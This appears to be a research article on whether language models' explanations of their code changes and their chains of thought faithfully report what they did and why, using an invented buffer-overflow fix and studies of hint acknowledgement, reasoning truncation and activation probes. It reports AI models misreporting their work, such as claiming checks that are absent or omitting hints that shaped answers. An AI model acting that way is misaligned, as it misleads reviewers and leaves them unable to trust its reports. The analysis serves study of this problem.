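# Post-hoc rationalization in language-model explanations of code changes

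## What an explanation of a code change claims, and two ways it can be false

Post-hoc rationalization means giving a plausible justification for something already settled without reporting how it came about. Researchers use the term for both people and language models, the programs that generate prose and code by continuing the text they receive. These models now fix software bugs, and they usually write an explanation of each fix. Some of these explanations describe the problem as the bug's reporter put it, or the repair the model intended to make, rather than the lines of code it changed.

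A bug fix produces several texts. First, a user or developer describes the problem in an issue report. Someone then edits the code, and version-control software such as Git computes the diff, which shows the lines the edit added and removed, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. The author saves the edit as a commit with a commit message. The author then opens a pull request, which has a title and a description and proposes adding the commit to the shared code base. Another developer, the reviewer, reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

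Coding agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it open files, run tests and save edits over many steps. The software keeps an action log of the tool calls it executes. As it works, the model often writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before its answer. When the agent finishes, it sends the user a work report on what it did and what resulted. All of this prose, from the chain of thought to the work report, counts as explanation. The diff and the action log do not count as explanation, and because software other than the model produces them, readers can check the prose against them.

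For *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 46 academic papers and a number of practitioners' guides, and also asked experienced open-source developers. About 93% of those developers said a message should both summarize what changed and give the reason. About 44% of the nearly 1,600 human-written messages in the sample did not meet that standard. Tian and colleagues also point out that older tools, which derived messages from the code alone, could supply the "what" but not the "why", because only the developer knows the intent until they write it down.

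When a language model explains why it changed code, "why" can mean either why the program needed the change or why the model wrote this change and not another. The two reasons are usually the same when programmers explain their own changes, but they can differ when a model explains its changes.

### A check in one function, claimed for two

Take an invented C program that parses network messages. Its issue report reads: "parse_header and parse_body each copy a message into a 256-byte buffer with the length field unchecked." A buffer is a fixed stretch of memory. A message longer than 256 bytes overwrites whatever lies behind it, which can crash the program or, in bad cases, let an attacker take it over. The model responds with this diff:

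```diff
--- a/parser.c
+++ b/parser.c
@@ -10,6 +10,8 @@ int parse_header(const uint8_t *src, size_t len)
 {
     char buf[256];
 
+    if (len > sizeof(buf))
+        return -1;
     memcpy(buf, src, len);
     return read_fields(buf, len);
 }
```

The two lines with a plus sign are new. They make parse_header return an error code before memcpy runs if the message is longer than the buffer. The diff does not change parse_body, so its copy is still unchecked. The model gives this explanation: "The length field was unchecked before the copy into a 256-byte buffer. The length is now validated before both copies, and oversized messages return -1."

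Most of that is fine. Phrase by phrase, the words match the two texts like this:

| Words in the explanation | Match in the issue report | Match in the diff |
|---|---|---|
| "length field was unchecked" | yes, nearly word for word | indirectly: the check is a new line |
| "256-byte buffer" | yes | yes, in an unchanged line |
| "now validated" | no, the report only complains of the lack | yes, for parse_header |
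| "return -1" | no | yes |
| "both copies" | yes, it names two functions | no, there is one copy |

The problem is the word "both", which fits the issue report but nothing in the diff. That match doesn't prove the word came from the report, because the model could also have taken it from a two-step plan of its own.

Models do produce half-repairs like this. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had three models repair bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and inspected 812 of the repairs by hand. For the bug JacksonDatabind-3, the developer's fix updates two paths that handle missing values, while Claude's patch updates only one. They call this partial semantic repair, and their counts for it add up to 52 of the 812. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a request for custom header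 rows when writing tables to a text format in astropy, a Python astronomy library. Claude's first patch handled the writing but left out the matching code for reading such tables back in. Both findings are about patches, and an explanation of a half-repair is false only if it presents the repair as complete.

### Descriptive accuracy and causal faithfulness

An explanation has descriptive accuracy if it correctly states what the diff changes and does. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "message-code inconsistency" for a mismatch between a description and the change it accompanies, and "phantom change" for a change that the description claims but the diff does not contain. The parser explanation lacks descriptive accuracy because the guard it claims in parse_body is a phantom change.

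Causal faithfulness is a different property: the explanation names what led the model to produce this diff. The idea comes from research on interpreting models, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness, how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's real reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Either can hold without the other. (Their survey of the vocabulary notes that some authors write "descriptive accuracy" when they mean faithfulness. The two terms stand for different things in what follows.)

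Suppose the model had written: "Adds a length check to parse_header and leaves parse_body alone, because only headers come from untrusted senders." The part before "because" summarizes the diff exactly. But suppose the model had seen a failing test that sends an overlong header, that it would have patched both functions without this test, and that considerations about senders did not affect its output. Then the model invented the reason, though the summary is still true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about explanations in general, that one can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful if the model reached the conclusion in another way.

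An explanation can also give the true reason for a change but describe the code falsely. Suppose an agent plans to guard both copies because the issue names both functions, and it edits according to that plan. It adds the check to parse_header, but the second edit fails. The agent then reports, "The issue names two unchecked copies, so I added a check before each," although the second copy is still unchecked.

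Writers on coding tools often treat the two demands as one. In *Position*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask that coding systems give justifications with "semantic faithfulness", meaning that a justification should reflect the system's internal process and also pass an automatic check against the code. Passing the check meets only one of these demands, which is easy to miss when one term covers both. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) separates the questions further. Its method, RETRACE, reconstructs from a patch the problem the patch seems to solve and compares that problem with the issue. It also compares the patch with the model's stated reasoning, then attributes the fault to the reasoning, the implementation or both. RETRACE should rate the parser diff "partial" against the issue. But comparing the patch with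 the stated reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning influenced the model.

The two properties also have to be checked differently. A competent programmer can check descriptive accuracy by reading the diff and, if the claim extends beyond it, the surrounding code. There is no such record for causal faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot supply one, because a person who finds an explanation convincing has measured only its plausibility. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to conclusions that vary by task and model. Faithfulness should probably also be measured by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. If several influences shaped a diff, an explanation that names only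 one of them is partly faithful.

### Rationalization and its lookalikes

An explanation of a code change is a post-hoc rationalization if the model wrote it to justify a diff that was already settled and it does not report how the diff came about. Work on chain of thought tends to stress the first condition. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines reasoning as post-hoc when the model has determined its answer before the reasoning text begins, and calls this a "pre-committed answer". A pure case is easy to build. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model on prompts that reveal the correct answer and then request plausible reasoning for it.

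However, an explanation written after a change can still be true, whether it comes from a programmer describing Monday's edit on Friday or a model writing a commit message. There is some evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are distinct in practice. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's prior belief was weak. Answers that stayed the same with and without a chain of thought, a common sign of post-hoc reasoning, occurred mostly where the belief was strong.

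Several other faults produce text that looks much like rationalization. One is the random slip, such as writing "128-byte buffer" where the code has 256. A second attempt will probably get the number right. Random slips have no consistent direction, whereas errors from rationalization tend to make the diff look as if it properly addresses the issue.

The false sentence would be a lie only if the model internally represented parse_body as still unguarded and stated the opposite in order to mislead the reader. The sentence alone is not evidence of that representation or that intent.

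A wrong diagnosis is an error about the bug. If the model had blamed the overflow on a small buffer and enlarged it to 512 bytes, the message "enlarges the buffer, which was too small" would describe the diff correctly and might well state the model's actual reason. The diagnosis would still be wrong, because a 600-byte message would overflow the new buffer too. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. In the bug JacksonCore-8, a Java function returns a text segment without checking whether it is null (missing). One repair system claimed in its explanation that returning the segment was itself the mistake, and its incorrect patch passed every available test.

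Their annotators marked 1,217 of 1,756 such explanations (69.3%) as incorrect, but they could see the bug, the developer's patch and the model's patch when they judged. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often explanations fail to match the models' own diffs. Models also misdiagnose faults when they only review code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports cases where a model correctly rejected faulty code but named the wrong kind of fault.

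A mismatch with the diff therefore does not by itself show rationalization. The same false "both copies" could come from the wording of the issue, a two-step plan of which the model carried out only one step, an edit that failed to save, a mistaken belief that parse_body calls parse_header, or a slip. A match does not rule out rationalization either, because a rationalization can describe the diff accurately and invent only the reason.

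Even researchers with far better data than one diff and one message are cautious on this point. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models comparison questions in both directions and found that some models argued plausibly for the same answer to both. They interpret this as rationalization of a hidden bias toward Yes or No, because the pattern is systematic and traces of the bias appear inside the model before it starts to reason. But they concede that they have not settled the direction of causation, since a change of wording might change which facts the model recalls.

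### What a false "both" costs a reviewer

Reviewers mostly read the description as well as the code, because a diff contains what changed but not the purpose of the change, or the places that should have changed and did not. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites an earlier finding that rationale is the information reviewers most need to understand a change, and that they get it mainly from the change description. In a survey reported in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026), 60% of respondents rated descriptions very or extremely important. Reviewers probably depend on the description more when an agent wrote the code, because they often have little other information about how the change came about; Gong and colleagues write that reviewers are forced to rely on it. None of this work singles out security fixes, but relying on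 the description is most dangerous there, because the reviewer's main question is whether the fix covers every route to the flaw, and "before both copies" is a claim about that coverage.

In the parser case, the added check is correct, and a test that sends an overlong header passes. The error is a missing guard, so no line in the diff shows it. The quick checks that Gong and colleagues recommend to reviewers would also miss it, because the diff is not empty and the description is long enough for two lines of code and contains no template phrases. To catch the error, the reviewer has to open parse_body, which the pull request does not change and which the explanation makes it seem unnecessary to read.

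If the reviewer merges on the strength of that sentence, the project closes the issue, ships a release that still contains the overflow in parse_body, and tells users to update. In a public repository, an attacker who reads the commit also learns what kind of flaw to look for in the neighbouring function. The message stays in the history, which Tian and colleagues describe as an audit trail and, for long-lived projects, perhaps the only source left once the original developers have gone. A maintainer who searches that history two years later for unguarded copies will read that both were fixed.

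## What the explanation is conditioned on, and in what order it is written

A language model writes an explanation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text already in the model's context. A model that explains a change it has just made samples the explanation E from p(E | X, P, D), the probability of each possible explanation given the issue report X, the model's plan P and the diff D. This procedure doesn't fix how much each text influences the explanation. In the parser example, X mentions two functions but D guards only one, and the model may still write "both" because X makes that word likely.

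### How much the explanation owes to the diff

To test whether a model uses the diff, one can keep the issue and the plan fixed and ask it to explain different diffs, such as one that guards parse_header, one that guards parse_body, and one that guards both. If the explanations differ accordingly, the model is using the diff. If they are nearly the same, they depend mainly on the issue and the plan, and a reader who already knows those learns almost nothing about the code.

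Conditional mutual information puts a number on this:

I(E; D | X, P) = H(E | X, P) − H(E | X, P, D)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(E | X, P) is how uncertain the wording of the explanation remains to someone who has read the issue and the plan, and H(E | X, P, D) is what remains after that person has also read the diff. When the difference is close to zero, the explanation depends on the task and hardly at all on the diff. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same construction in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, where I(Y; C | X) is the information that a chain of thought C adds about the correct code Y, beyond the problem statement X. They treat it as a conceptual framework and measure proxies, mainly how many programs pass their tests.

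The quantity is easy to over-interpret. A low value can mean that the diffs hardly vary. If a model with this issue and this plan nearly always writes the same patch, D adds little information, however carefully the model reads it. This is why some experiments swap in a different diff. A high value does not guarantee accuracy either. A model that wrote "both" whenever it had guarded one function, and "one" whenever it had guarded two, would score as high as a model that always described the diff correctly. Because the value covers the whole text, it could also be high for explanations that pick up variable names from each new diff but repeat the same false "both" every time. The quantity does not measure causal faithfulness.

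### What the word "both" is worth to a reviewer

For a reviewer, the useful version of the question concerns a single claim. The following numbers are invented. Before reading the explanation, the reviewer thinks the chance that the patch guards both functions is 0.7. The model writes "both" with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.80 when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's belief after reading "both" should be

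(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

which is barely a change. If the model writes "both" for only 0.05 of the half-repairs, the same calculation gives 0.665 / 0.680 ≈ 0.98.

| | Model that tracks the task | Model that tracks the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "both" when true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of "both" when false | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| False "both" per 100 repairs | 24 | 1.5 |
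| Belief after reading "both" | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Belief after an explanation without "both" | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Information in the claim | 0.04 bits | 0.62 bits |

The most that any claim could supply here is 0.88 bits, the reviewer's initial uncertainty.

The two models behave identically on complete repairs, so a test that used only good patches could not distinguish them. For the task-tracking model, 73% of "both" claims are true, almost entirely because 70% of its repairs are complete. If it completed 95% of its repairs, about 96% of its "both" claims would be true, even though its descriptions would depend no more on the diff. A count of accurate descriptions therefore partly measures how often the patches are good, and the informative cases are those where the code falls short of the task.

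### Reasoning, then code

Jin and colleagues write this order as P(Y | X) ≈ P(C | X) · P(Y | X, C), where the model produces reasoning C from the problem X, then code Y from both. No diff exists while the model is reasoning, so a sentence like "I'll check the length before both copies" is a prediction, and it can't misread the diff or justify lines that already exist. It could still justify an answer the model has in effect settled on, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. The model can also depart from its reasoning, for example by planning two checks and writing one. If the tool then shows the user the reasoning as the explanation, it will falsely describe the code as having both checks.

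The factor P(Y | X, C) allows that departure, because the code depends on the problem as well as the reasoning, and the problem may have more influence. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found something similar in T5, a small language model, on commonsense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one copy to answer from the question plus a written rationale. As they added more noise to the rationales, the rationales first made the answers worse and then stopped doing so. They think the model probably stopped using the rationale and answered from the question alone.

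A system can make the answer depend on the explanation by hiding the question from the model that answers. Researchers call such pipelines faithful by construction, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that they lose accuracy. On one version of the commonsense questions, a model given only human-written rationales and the answer choices got 68.6% right, while a model also given the question got 80.8%. The equivalent for a bug fix would be a coding model given the plan but not the issue. It would have to follow the plan, without access to any details the plan left out.

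Jin and colleagues gave pairs of smaller and larger models identical structured-reasoning prompts for writing code. When only one model in a pair succeeded, it was the larger one about 67% of the time, and the smaller models' recurring failures included what the paper calls "reasoning-execution alignment". Structured reasoning raised the share of programs that passed every test at the first attempt by 5–12% on average, but a separate model, GPT-5-Mini, wrote that reasoning. The gain therefore shows that a model can use a good plan written by another model, and is weak evidence that a model follows its own.

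Training experiments give further evidence that a model's code may not depend on the reasoning written before it. For *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a data set that separates reasoning from code, which let them train models on either order. Training on code first and reasoning second gave a 9.86% relative improvement over the usual order. Their plain-language summary adds that learning to reason first did not significantly improve the code. An explanation written last cannot have helped with the code above it, so the gain must come from what training changed inside the model. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the code and did not test whether the explanations were true. Still, if models can write good code without reasoning first, then reasoning that precedes good code need not have produced it. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*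 (2026) identifies the same gap in the wider literature, where evaluations mostly score final answers and do not show whether the reasoning changed the result.

An explanation written before the code may be modeled on explanations written after it. Li and Mooney (2024) had a large model explain finished solutions to competitive-programming problems, then trained a smaller model, which they call the Reasoner, on the problems and explanations alone. The Reasoner learns to write the kind of explanation that the large model wrote after seeing the solution, but it does so before any code exists.

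### Code, then explanation, in the same context

In this case, the model writes the commit message or work report after finishing its edits, with everything earlier still in context. The diff is already settled, so the explanation cannot have shaped it, and any rationalization is post hoc in the strict sense. As long as the edits remain in context, the model also cannot have lacked information about them. Almost any other error is still possible, from copying a mistaken "both" from the issue to inventing a reason for a correct summary.

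An agent's context often holds a long series of edit commands and tool replies instead of a tidy diff. If the second edit failed, the only trace may be an error message many steps back, whereas the issue and the plan describe the two-function repair in plain prose. What remains in the context also depends on the product. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) introduced memory between sessions for its coding agent, Copilot. Before that, when a reviewer requested changes, the agent started a new session and had to explore the repository and read the same files again, perhaps without its original plan. According to GitHub, Copilot also does not see comments added to an issue after it is assigned. X is then the issue as it stood at assignment, and an explanation can match that text while contradicting the issue as the reviewer now reads it.

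Wiegreffe and colleagues also studied this order, using a joint T5 model trained to write the answer and then the rationale. They argue that a rationale should depend on both the question and the predicted answer. They had another model guess the correct answer from rationales alone. On the original version of the commonsense questions, it scored 62.0% with the joint model's rationales, 53.5% with rationales from a model that had seen only questions, and 84.8% with human-written ones. The joint model's rationales therefore carried more information about the answer than the question-only model's, though the joint model may simply have understood the questions better.

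They then tested whether the answer and rationale are linked inside the joint model. In one test, they added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input. On the commonsense questions, answers and rationales both stayed about as good at low noise, and both got sharply worse at about the same noise level. In the other test, they deleted the input words that mattered most for the answer and retrained the model. This made the rationales worse than deleting random words did. Deleting the words that mattered for the rationale also made the answers worse.

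Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Both tests disturb the input, which the answer and the rationale share, so a model could pass them by deriving each from the question, without using the answer to produce the rationale. In the notation above, E and D would be strongly associated while I(E; D | X) was zero. The same can happen with bug fixes. Explanations will usually agree with diffs because both respond to the issue, but they will disagree when the diff departs from the issue.

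### A fresh call that sees only the diff

Some tools pass the finished change to a new model call. For example, the prompt in *aigitcommit 1.7.1*, the Docs.rs documentation for a small commit-message generator, contains the diffs, the recent commit history, and an instruction to use the history only for style. It doesn't include the issue or the plan, so the model can't copy from them unless their wording appears in a code comment or an earlier commit message. For the parser diff, the model would probably write something like "Add length check to parse_header". If it falsely wrote "both", it would have to be misreading the diff or guessing.

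This order also has drawbacks. The message is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it that the issue named a second function. The model inferred any reason the message includes from the code, perhaps correctly, without access to what led the original model to write that code.

A model given only a diff may not make much use of the code in it. Dong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation*, examined five systems trained to turn Java diffs into messages. Between 86% and 90% of the generated messages fitted one of four stock patterns, such as "Add missing ..." or "Fix ... in ...", compared with about 47% of the human ones. When they replaced every token of code with the mark that begins its line (a plus, a minus or a blank), the best system's score for overlap with the human messages fell only from 17.48 to 15.42. That was still higher than two of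 the other systems scored with the full code. In one case, a developer had trimmed the whitespace from scripts before compiling them, and all five systems produced a vague "Fix" message.

These systems were small and far weaker than the models that now write commit messages, which may not behave the same way. But they show how an explanation can depend on the diff without depending on what the code means. Because the parser diff only adds lines, a system of this kind could correctly write "Add missing check" based on the plus signs alone.

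An explanation written in a fresh model call can still be conditioned on the task. Aider is a coding tool that commits its own edits, and its *Git integration* page describes a separate model that receives the diffs and the chat history. The chat normally includes the user's request, so that model can copy a word such as "both" from it as easily as the model that made the edits.

### A description posted when work starts

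Copilot opens a draft pull request when it begins work. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025) describes a change to the initial title, which had previously been the user's original prompt. A title or description written at this stage depends on X and perhaps on P, but it cannot depend on D because there is no diff yet. The model has therefore not misread or rationalized anything. But if nobody revises the text, every later departure from the request makes the text false or incomplete. For example, a pull request keeps the title "Check lengths in parse_header and parse_body" even though it checks only one of them, and changes the agent made along the way go unmentioned. Sometimes the leftover text is obvious, such as "I'm starting to work on it", one of the template phrases in Gong and colleagues' quick checks.

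I(E; D | X, P) can be above zero even when the model wrote E before D existed, because the agent may reread its description as it works and follow it. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether the description influenced the diff or the diff influenced the description. A match between an early description and the final diff may mean that the agent followed the description.

A coding tool's designers can choose whether it leaves a stale description in place. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) that the agent would revise the title and body as it addressed reviewers' comments. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025) describes the agent updating the body with a summary of changes when it finishes. A revised description has the strengths and weaknesses of any explanation a model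 writes after the code. Anyone who counts false descriptions in old pull requests needs to know which version of the tool wrote them.

### Why the task might outweigh the diff

The order of writing determines which errors are possible, but it doesn't explain why a model with the diff in its context would still write "both". Several causes could explain this, and each would lead to different predictions.

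One possible cause is that the issue and the plan are easier to reuse than the code. They already contain the kind of sentences an explanation needs, while the meaning of the code has to be worked out. There is some evidence that models are worse at working this out than at writing code. *CodeReasoner* (2025) notes that models of about seven billion parameters come within a few percentage points of much larger ones at writing short programs, but fall behind by up to 20 points on benchmarks that test reasoning about code. Those models are small by 2026 standards, and the gap may be narrower in current agents. If reuse is the cause, false claims should repeat the wording or scope of the issue or the plan. They should be rarer when those texts are removed from the context, and more common when the code's effect is hard to work out.

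The errors may also come from the human commit messages in the training data. Developers often state what they meant to achieve, and a model may have learned to present that purpose as an accomplished fact. Work by Dong and colleagues partly supports this explanation. As they gradually lowered the share of stock-pattern messages in the training set, the share in the output also fell, so their systems did learn patterns from the training messages. They did not measure how often human messages state intent, or how often the code falls short of it. If this explanation is right, the errors should follow the conventions of commit messages, and some should persist even in a fresh call that sees only the diff. They should be less common when the user asks for an unusual format, such as a line-by-line account.

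Grading could also cause these errors, though this is a hypothesis. Developers tune models with rewards from people or automatic graders, and a grader who reads the report without comparing it with the diff may prefer "both copies are now safe" to "I fixed one and didn't get to the other". The closest work in the literature on code justifications is a proposal by Xu and colleagues for training models to justify their code. In their example, a server should accept only .png files as user avatars, and the model earns the reward only if its justification discusses that restriction. On its own, this reward could also go to a justification that mentions a check missing from the code. They propose another reward for giving consistent justifications to rewritten versions of a program that behave the same way, but a model could earn that too by giving every program the same justification. They also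 ask for an automatic check against the code, which ought to catch some of these failures. If grading is the cause, the errors should mostly overstate success and completeness, increase over the course of reward training, and occur even when the diff is two lines long.

The model may also never have had the whole diff, since long diffs can exceed what a tool will put in a prompt. The design note *GitContext service and AI diff tool use*, from a small open-source project, describes a model that starts writing a description from summary statistics and can fetch the diff of one file or one commit. For the parser change, those statistics would be the file name and a count of two added lines, with no function named. If this is the cause, errors should be more common in longer changes, concentrated in the parts the model did not see, and should drop sharply when the tool puts the complete diff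 immediately before the request. Missing context cannot explain a false "both" about a short diff that the model was shown in full.

The causes can also work together. A model without the diff has little to draw on except the issue, and a grader that rewards completeness would make the model likely to write "both" where it lacks information.

### The case for ordinary error

A skeptic could argue that none of this needs a special theory, because people and models both drop qualifiers or turn one item into two when they summarize, and a commit message is a summary. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) gives this view some support. In its large comparison, agents' and humans' pull requests both showed high alignment between description and code, with the agents slightly ahead. This is evidence against the claim that agents' descriptions are generally worse than people's. It is weaker evidence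 about what causes the errors, because the task-tracking model in the numerical example would also look well aligned if most of its repairs were complete, and an overall measure of alignment is probably too coarse to detect one wrong word.

If the errors are ordinary, a model should describe two guards as one about as often as it describes one guard as two, make similar mistakes about diffs it didn't write, and be little affected by the wording of the issue. One test is to rewrite the parser issue so that it names only parse_header, leave the diff unchanged, and ask for the explanation again. If "both" disappears, the word came from the issue. The skeptic could reply that mixing up two sources in the same context is itself an ordinary summarization error, but then the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

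## Experiments on whether stated reasoning produces the answer

To test causal faithfulness, researchers change the prompt, the reasoning or the model's internal state and see what happens to the answer. They have run most of these experiments on questions with very short answers, such as "yes" or one of four options, which limits what we can conclude about code from the results.

### Influences the reasoning leaves out

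*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023), the worked examples in the prompt were biased towards a particular answer. The model's answer followed the bias, but its reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the examples.

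Later studies plant a hint in the question. Many test reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write long chains of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found lower rates with six kinds of hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Those figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

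Young gave each model 498 exam and science questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged a hint from unauthorized access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation 35.5%.

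These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's second classifier, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because any mention of what the professor believed was enough to pass. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) criticizes this kind of scoring because reasoning can mention a user's preference once and endorse the preferred answer without ever saying that the preference decided it. The paper proposes counting only a stated intention to follow the cue. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's, and Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser criterion and possibly an updated model. Young also ran each question only once without a hint,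 so some answers may have switched by chance rather than because of the hint.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. That may be too strong, since the prompt required exactly one option and a short reply would not be expected to explain where the answer came from.

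Reasoning that omits a hint may still have helped produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a further test for cases that fail the hint test, in which the whole chain of thought is replaced with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it despite omitting the hint.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether stated reasoning produces the answer, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for an answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences are probably post hoc. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions,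 and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

A second test replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test. Two more tests checked whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its content. Replacing it with a row of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, which is evidence that the benefit did not come from information hidden in the phrasing.

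Reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. Coding studies that rely on pass rates could miss this kind of influence.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on the chain of thought when it can already answer the question confidently.

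Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar effect of difficulty in newer models. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The type of corruption does not explain the difference, because the model followed corrupted numbers to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model and, more weakly, in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The latter model followed fewer errors overall.

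When a model recovers the right answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. But the model could reject the mistake and still depend on the correct steps before it. It is also risky to conclude that a model needs its own reasoning because it follows an inserted mistake. Experiments on pre-committed answers, which the model settles before it reasons, show that a model can follow inserted bad reasoning even when it does not need reasoning of its own.

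### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five small models with at most nine billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. In four tasks with two possible answers each, the models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

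They first replaced the reasoning with dots, or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. They then looked for the answer inside the model. For 500 training questions per task, they recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted:

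w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result is a difference-of-means probe, a direction w that points from "no" towards "yes". A new question scores higher the more closely its activations align with w. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
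|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports plausibility | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.688–0.878 |

On anachronisms, the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach the answer, but misleading reasoning usually changed their answers. The probe performed worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing. The removal results show that a model can reach the answer without reasoning, but they don't show that it did so independently of the reasoning when it was present.

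A probe that predicts the answer may not have found a stored answer. When a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, for example, the probe may be responding to the obvious anachronism. Cox and colleagues similarly think the probes pick up general concepts such as "impossible", which determine the answer in context.

To see whether the direction affects the answer, they added it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

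x̃_t = x_t + αw

x_t is the activation at token t, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer, with |α| up to 20. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions orthogonal to w. The control also flipped answers, at rates approaching the 50% expected from guessing, but the probe direction flipped more in every case. The difference was clearest in the largest model of each family.

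Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged the reasoning in the flipped cases on two points: whether it contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion followed. This gave three patterns:

- Confabulation is a false premise that supports the wrong answer. One model judged a sports sentence plausible after stating that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- Non-entailment is a set of true premises with a conclusion that does not follow. One model stated correctly that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
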